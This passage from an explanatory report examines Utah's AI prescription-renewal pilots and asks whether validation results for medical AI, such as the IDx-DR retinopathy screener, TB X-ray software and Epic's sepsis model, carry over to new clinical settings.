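The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who runs the AI policy office, wants more expertise involved so that pilots are done well and can realistically expand.

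### Responsibility and expansion

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little and renewals add unpaid work to doctors' heavy load. Her main concerns are who is responsible for an injury and what she calls "scope creep", in which a service or regulator accepts one use of AI and soon finds itself accepting many more.

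Normally, the physician who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not yet decided whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions has the same responsibility. Under the agreement, each renewal carries a physician's name, but the state's licensing division will not discipline physicians merely for being named as the prescriber when they relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. In phase three, most renewals could therefore carry the name of a physician who never saw the case.

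Patients can still sue, but Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

AI prescribing has expanded quickly, as Mello warned. Utah has approved renewals by Legion Health and a third company, August AI, and the state asked the licensing board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for acne (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Physicians review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 within about a week, then spot-check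 at least 10% a month.

If reviewers found no errors in those first two stages, the results would support upper limits on the error rate of only 3% and 0.75%. These are weaker than Doctronic's 1.2% and 0.3%, even though choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one. The lower risk of acne creams may justify reviewing fewer cases. Nolla's plan is better in that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

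Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026. The state can extend it but doesn't seem to have published a decision. An extension would be a chance to add the pass marks that Legion already has. By Legion's first standard of more than 98%, neither the 91% nor the 97% would be enough for phase two.

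## Whether a validation result holds in another setting

Doctronic's urgent-care study provided little evidence about prescription renewals because the task was different. A result can also fail to apply in a new place even when the task is the same. A clinic that buys eye-screening software because it matched expert graders elsewhere is relying on the following being the same in both places: the patients, the equipment and its operators, the definition of a positive result, the skill of the graders, and what happens to people after a referral.

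Tests of IDx-DR in several countries show most of these effects. The product checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

### The American trial of IDx-DR

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software at ten American primary care sites in 2017. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and were given four hours' training. If the software rejected the images three times, the staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again.

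Certified photographers then took stereoscopic pictures of each participant's eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first set, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades retinal images for clinical trials, classified the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. A case was positive if either eye had macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, or more than mild retinopathy.

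The targets, set in advance with FDA input, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Among the 819 participants with both results, the software referred 173 of the 198 who had the disease. In the main analysis, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, after correcting the specificity for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through.

Both figures are above the targets, but the trial formally tested only whether the software beat 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. Abràmoff founded the company that paid for the trial, although an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

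Unreadable images made little difference to accuracy. The software gave no result for 33 people whom the reading centre had graded, and ten of them had the disease. If a clinic refers everyone without a result, sensitivity becomes 88.0% and uncorrected specificity becomes 86.3%.

The software cleared 581 people, 25 of whom (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. It referred all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

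An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to fall in the trial. In the laboratory, graders had judged the same photographs as the software, so damage outside the frame did not count as a miss. The trial also used newly trained staff and ordinary patients. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed a diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician interpreting the image. Retinal Physician lists two other eye-screening systems that now have American clearance.

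### The same software in California and Germany

Two later studies compared IDx-DR with examinations by eye specialists. Dow, Khan and colleagues followed a year of routine use at seven clinics linked to Stanford University (*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) studied 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*). Nearly all the photographs came from the camera model used in the American trial, but staff in both studies did not use eye drops. The sensitivity and specificity figures in the table cover only people with readable photographs.

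| | American trial | Stanford clinics | Karlsburg hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Reading centre | Eye examination | Eye examination |
| No result from the software | 3.9% | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| Sensitivity of IDx-DR | 87.2% | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Specificity of IDx-DR | 90.7% | 60.3% | 83.0% |
| Sensitivity of specialists reading photographs | Not tested | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| Specificity of specialists reading photographs | Not tested | 96.9% | 99.4% |

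In both later studies, the software found more of the disease than specialists looking at photographs, but it also raised many more false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* also reports a low specificity of 68.5% for IDx-DR, with a sensitivity of 95.9%. In studies cited by Dow and colleagues, its sensitivity was 65% at one German site and 100% at a Spanish hospital.

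The Stanford figures need correcting before they can be compared with the trial's. They come from only 80 people who had an eye examination, most of them because the software had referred them or could not read their photographs. This is verification bias, as in the Shanghai scoliosis study, and the same correction applies. The counts in the second and third columns below follow from the published percentages. The last column assumes that unexamined people had the disease as often as examined people with the same result.

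| Software's result | Examined | With disease | All readable visits | Estimated with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 44 | 21 | 147 | 70 |
| Cleared | 36 | 1 | 629 | 17 |

On this estimate, sensitivity was about 80% and specificity about 89%, much closer to the American trial's results than the published figures were. But the sensitivity estimate depends on a single missed case among 36 cleared patients, and the range consistent with chance runs from about 44% to 99%. The Stanford study therefore cannot show that IDx-DR was more sensitive there than in the trial.

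Karlsburg is better evidence, because an ophthalmologist examined every patient through widened pupils, whatever the software's result. Poschkamp and colleagues give two sensitivities, 90.2% for people with readable photographs and 52.7% for everyone. The lower figure counts patients without a result as undetected, which would be right if the clinic sent them home. If the clinic instead sends them to an ophthalmologist, as a triage service should, 295 of the 313 people with more than mild retinopathy (94%) are referred. The software clears 816 people, of whom 18 (2.2%) have more than mild retinopathy.

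With the software, an ophthalmologist would have to examine 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software gave no result. A specialist reading the photographs would have referred 656. When many images are unreadable, the software can still be safe but save much less work than its maker's trial suggests.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes at the same hospital, probably in many of the same patients. Only 32% of patients whose smaller pupil was under 3 mm got a result. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those without one were over 60. The photographer's practice also affected how often the software rejected images. It rejected 46.9% of one medical student's image sets on the first day, none on the fourth, and 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Staff could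 not retake rejected photographs, so a clinic that allows retakes should expect a better overall figure than the study's.

A change of camera also calls for new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the company ran at eight American primary care sites when it adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one lower-contrast image of each eye. This is a sensible precedent for a service that wants to replace its cameras and keep its software.

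### What counts as a positive

A Dutch study compared IDx-DR with three retina specialists under two grading scales. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that its sensitivity to referable retinopathy was 91% under one scale and 68% under the other, with specificity of 84% and 86%. The scales set different thresholds for referral, so some cases were correct all-clears under one and misses under the other. A clinic that relied on the 91% figure but referred patients by the stricter scale would expect to miss 9 of every 100 people with referable retinopathy, but would miss 32.

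The way a study counts unreadable images can change the definition less visibly. *Results of Automated Retinal Image Analysis for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* tested an earlier program on 3,460 people in Nakuru, Kenya, most of whom did not have diabetes. It gives a sensitivity of 91.0%, but the calculation counts 334 cases as correctly detected disease because both the graders and the program classed them as unreadable. Among readable cases, the program found 91 of 113 people with the disease, or 80.5%. The 91.0% figure measures how well the program picked out cases needing attention, but a service could easily mistake it for the share of retinopathy found.

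People reading the photographs may also notice diseases that the software was not designed to find. In the American trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes a Korean workflow that clears negative images without an ophthalmologist but covers only three diseases, not including glaucoma. A clinic whose graders used to report suspected glaucoma will find fewer cases unless it has another way to look for them.

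### How far the graders move the score

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much the choice of graders matters. Three retina specialists graded the same 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table compares their original grades with the consensus, for moderate or worse retinopathy.

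| Reference standard | Share of consensus cases recognised |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88.1% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100% by definition |

A single specialist missed about one case in four or five. Even a majority vote, which the Wisconsin readers used with better images, missed 12% of the cases that the specialists found through discussion. These figures may understate how often specialists miss cases, since each of them helped form the consensus.

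Many disagreements were about details that determine whether a patient is referred. Graders mistook specks of dust on the lens for disease, or disagreed about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) or a haemorrhage. If the dot is the only abnormality in the image, that distinction can change the grade from mild to moderate retinopathy.

A weak reference standard can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Krause and colleagues compared their new software with an older version by the area under the curve, the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. The area rose from 0.942 to 0.986 when they used the consensus as the reference standard. It rose less when they used the majority vote, because some of the new software's correct answers were counted as errors.

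Grader error cannot explain all the false alarms at Stanford and Karlsburg, though. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease by consensus, and a single specialist used as the reference recognises 78 of them. Perfect software would refer all 100, and the study would record 22 false alarms among the 922 people the specialist considered healthy, but specificity would still be 97.6%. In at least two of roughly 23 apparent false alarms at Stanford, close inspection found a haemorrhage that the eye examination had not recorded. Most of the others were probably due to poor images, borderline cases or a cautious threshold.

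Testing software against human graders is more misleading when both miss the same cases. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* compared Vietnamese graders with a British reference standard. Before special training, the graders found only 10% to 19% of referable retinopathy, counting unreadable images. If 100 patients had the disease and such graders recognised 15, software that referred the same 15 and missed the other 85 would have a sensitivity of 100% when measured against their grades.

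Even senior clinicians can disagree when they grade images. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish retina specialists without extra grading training judged images from 335 screening visits. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild retinopathy, they agreed on the severity in only two. A clinic that wants to check software against its own staff needs to train them on a written definition first, and have them discuss the cases they disagree on.

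### Thresholds that have to be set locally

The Karlsburg researchers also tested RetCAD, a rival program that scores retinopathy from 0 to 5. On the manufacturer's scale, a score above 2 means more than mild disease. At that threshold, RetCAD's sensitivity in Karlsburg was 70.4% and its specificity 93.9%. In the comparison of the same two products mentioned above, the figures were 88.0% and 94.7%.

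Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the referral threshold to 0.1, which raised sensitivity to 93.6% and reduced specificity to 69.1%. They chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same patients, so it would probably perform slightly worse on new patients, but the change is too large for this to explain most of it. A hospital using the original threshold would have missed nearly 30% of the people with readable photographs who needed a referral.

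Tuberculosis programmes have more experience with this problem. In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended allowing software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over. People who score above the threshold have a sputum test, and those who score below it may go home without anyone looking at the X-ray. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence for it as low-certainty.

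In the evaluations that WHO reviewed, specificity in screening ranged from 23% to 66% at thresholds that gave a sensitivity of about 90%. Among 10,000 people without tuberculosis, that would mean 3,400 unnecessary sputum tests at the highest specificity and 7,700 at the lowest. WHO advises each programme to choose its threshold from local data, and has published a toolkit for this jointly with TDR, a research programme it hosts. A programme collects X-ray scores and sputum results from local people, works out how many cases it would miss and how many tests it would need at each threshold, and picks one it can afford.

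Fehr and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis in rural South Africa*, ran a pilot before screening 9,914 people, then set a low threshold of 25 on the software's scale of 0 to 100. They confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, including 19 whose X-rays a radiologist had judged normal. About four in five of the 99 had no symptoms, so they had a sputum test only because of the software's score. Fehr and colleagues concluded that each population needs its own pilot.

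A validation result may not hold in another setting partly because the mix of patients differs. When Qin and colleagues first analysed the Dhaka X-rays used in the CoDoC study, all five programs did worse in people over 60 and in people with previous tuberculosis. Old scars can look like active disease, so a district with many former patients may need a different threshold from a neighbouring district.

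A programme can choose a threshold this way only if it also tests people with low scores. In the South African survey, people who scored below 25 and had no symptoms had no sputum test, so nobody knows how many cases a lower threshold would have found. A calibration study should test a random sample of these people and weight the results, as a directed audit does.

### Trouble in Thai clinics and American hospitals

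Beede and colleagues (2020) observed 11 Thai clinics as they began using Google's diabetic eye screening software, which had done very well in earlier tests. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the software rejected 21% of the 1,838 images they submitted in the first six months. The protocol sent those patients to a specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even when the nurse thought the retina looked healthy. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses advised patients not to take part because they might have to travel for nothing.

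The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images before the patient had to travel. A later Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software detected sight-threatening retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, at nearly the same specificity. The early problems therefore came mostly from the photography, the internet connections and the rule for unreadable images, which a test on stored photographs could not have revealed.

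Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area of only 0.63.

At the threshold tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a hospital would have gained very little by treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

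Epic had also defined sepsis differently from the researchers. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. Michigan's result therefore doesn't show how accurate the new version is, but it does show why a hospital should measure that accuracy itself.

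### Silent running before live use

A service can find many of these problems through silent running, with the software scoring its cases while staff make every decision as usual. The service needs to:

1. count every case the software rejects, including those where staff could not get an image at all;
2. have trained graders judge the cases it would refer and a random sample of those it would clear, without seeing its results;
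3. choose the threshold from some of these cases and measure the errors in the rest.

The sample of cleared cases has to be random, or the service will repeat the mistake in the Stanford figures. If the software refers 190 of 200 people with the condition, its sensitivity is probably between 91% and 98%. To find 200 such people, a clinic would need 2,000 patients if 10% have the condition and 20,000 if 1% do, so the check takes longer for rarer diseases. The clinic could add known cases from its own archive, a form of seeded test, provided they came from the same cameras and were not all obvious.

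Researchers in Hong Kong followed silent running with a randomised trial. According to Retina Today, screening programmes usually look for macular oedema in ordinary photographs, relying on indirect signs, so they refer many people who do not have it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong developed software that reads OCT scans of these patients as a second test. It also flags scans that are too poor to read or give an uncertain result.

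The silent stage ran from February 2020 to July 2023 and included 603 patients with diabetes at a hospital triage unit, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Powered OCT Improves Diabetic Eye Screening Efficiency*. The software's sensitivity was 98.8% and its specificity was 90.7%. It classified 7.2% of scans as unreadable and 4.4% as uncertain.

The team then enrolled 276 people whom the territory's screening programme had referred with suspected macular oedema. For 137 of them, the decision to refer depended on both the photographs and the software's reading of the OCT scan. The others followed standard practice. HealthDay (2026) reports that the study, published in *JAMA* in June 2026, found the new arrangement non-inferior to standard practice and that it could reduce unnecessary referrals.

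Ophthalmology 360's *AI-OCT reduces false-positive referrals for diabetic macular edema* adds that nobody in the software group who avoided a referral had macular oedema, but few patients can have avoided one. The university, CUHK, says that the software screened out 60% of false-positive referrals. Even if all 137 people had been false positives, 60% would be only 82. By the rule of three, no misses among 82 people is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.7%. If half of the 137 really had oedema, only about 41 people avoided a referral, and the limit rises to about 7%.

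The trial is good evidence that the software cuts referrals, and the silent stage is better evidence of its accuracy. Neither covers people whose photographs looked normal, because those people never had an OCT scan. In the American trial of IDx-DR, OCT showed oedema in 19 people, and the reading centre could identify only six of them from their photographs. A programme that adds the Hong Kong software would still miss people whose oedema doesn't show in photographs unless it gave them an OCT scan too.

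### What happens after a referral

Silent running also cannot show whether patients act on a result. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* compared how many patients with a referable result then saw an eye specialist under three arrangements at an American university. Either AI alone produced the result, people read the images, or people also took part after the AI.

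| Arrangement | Patients who followed up | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 99 of 279 | 35.5% |
| People only | 14 of 117 | 12.0% |
| AI, then people | 12 of 103 | 11.7% |

Faster results probably explain the gap, since patients screened by AI alone got theirs sooner. The comparison was not randomised, and the count may omit patients who went to a different clinic. Still, the gap could matter more than a moderate difference in accuracy.

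At Stanford, Dow and colleagues calculated that having a specialist re-read every positive result would raise specificity from 60.3% to 98.2% without lowering sensitivity. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy are screened under each arrangement, the software refers 95 of them, and they follow up at the rates in the table. About 34 would see a specialist after an AI result alone, and about 11 after a human re-reading. Re-reading would spare many healthy people an appointment, but most people who needed one would not get it unless the clinic also sped up the results or booked the appointments itself.

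A service can learn whether a validation result holds in its own setting only by putting the AI into use, so it should begin with a limited number of patients and track them until they have had their appointments. Faster results from the AI may achieve little in a country where patients wait a year for a specialist.

### What one sector can borrow from another

A service can reuse another service's method of proving a miss rate much more easily than it can reuse the rate itself. An airport can run new scanner software for a month without acting on its output to count how many bags it would refer, but it still needs test bags to measure misses. An eye clinic sees plenty of real disease, so it can use known cases mainly to test its graders. A breast screening programme must also count interval cancers.

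Utah could adapt the Córdoba breast-screening design for prescription renewals. Doctronic's AI and an outside physician would decide independently on the same requests. If they disagreed, the patient would get the more cautious decision until a panel settled the disagreement. The physician would also need the patient's full record in at least a sample of cases.

The state would still have to choose its own pass mark. In the American trial, IDx-DR missed 25 people who had more than mild retinopathy, but photographs a year later might detect the disease in many of them in time to treat it. The state can't infer from this how many patients on blood thinners can safely receive a renewal that a physician would have stopped.
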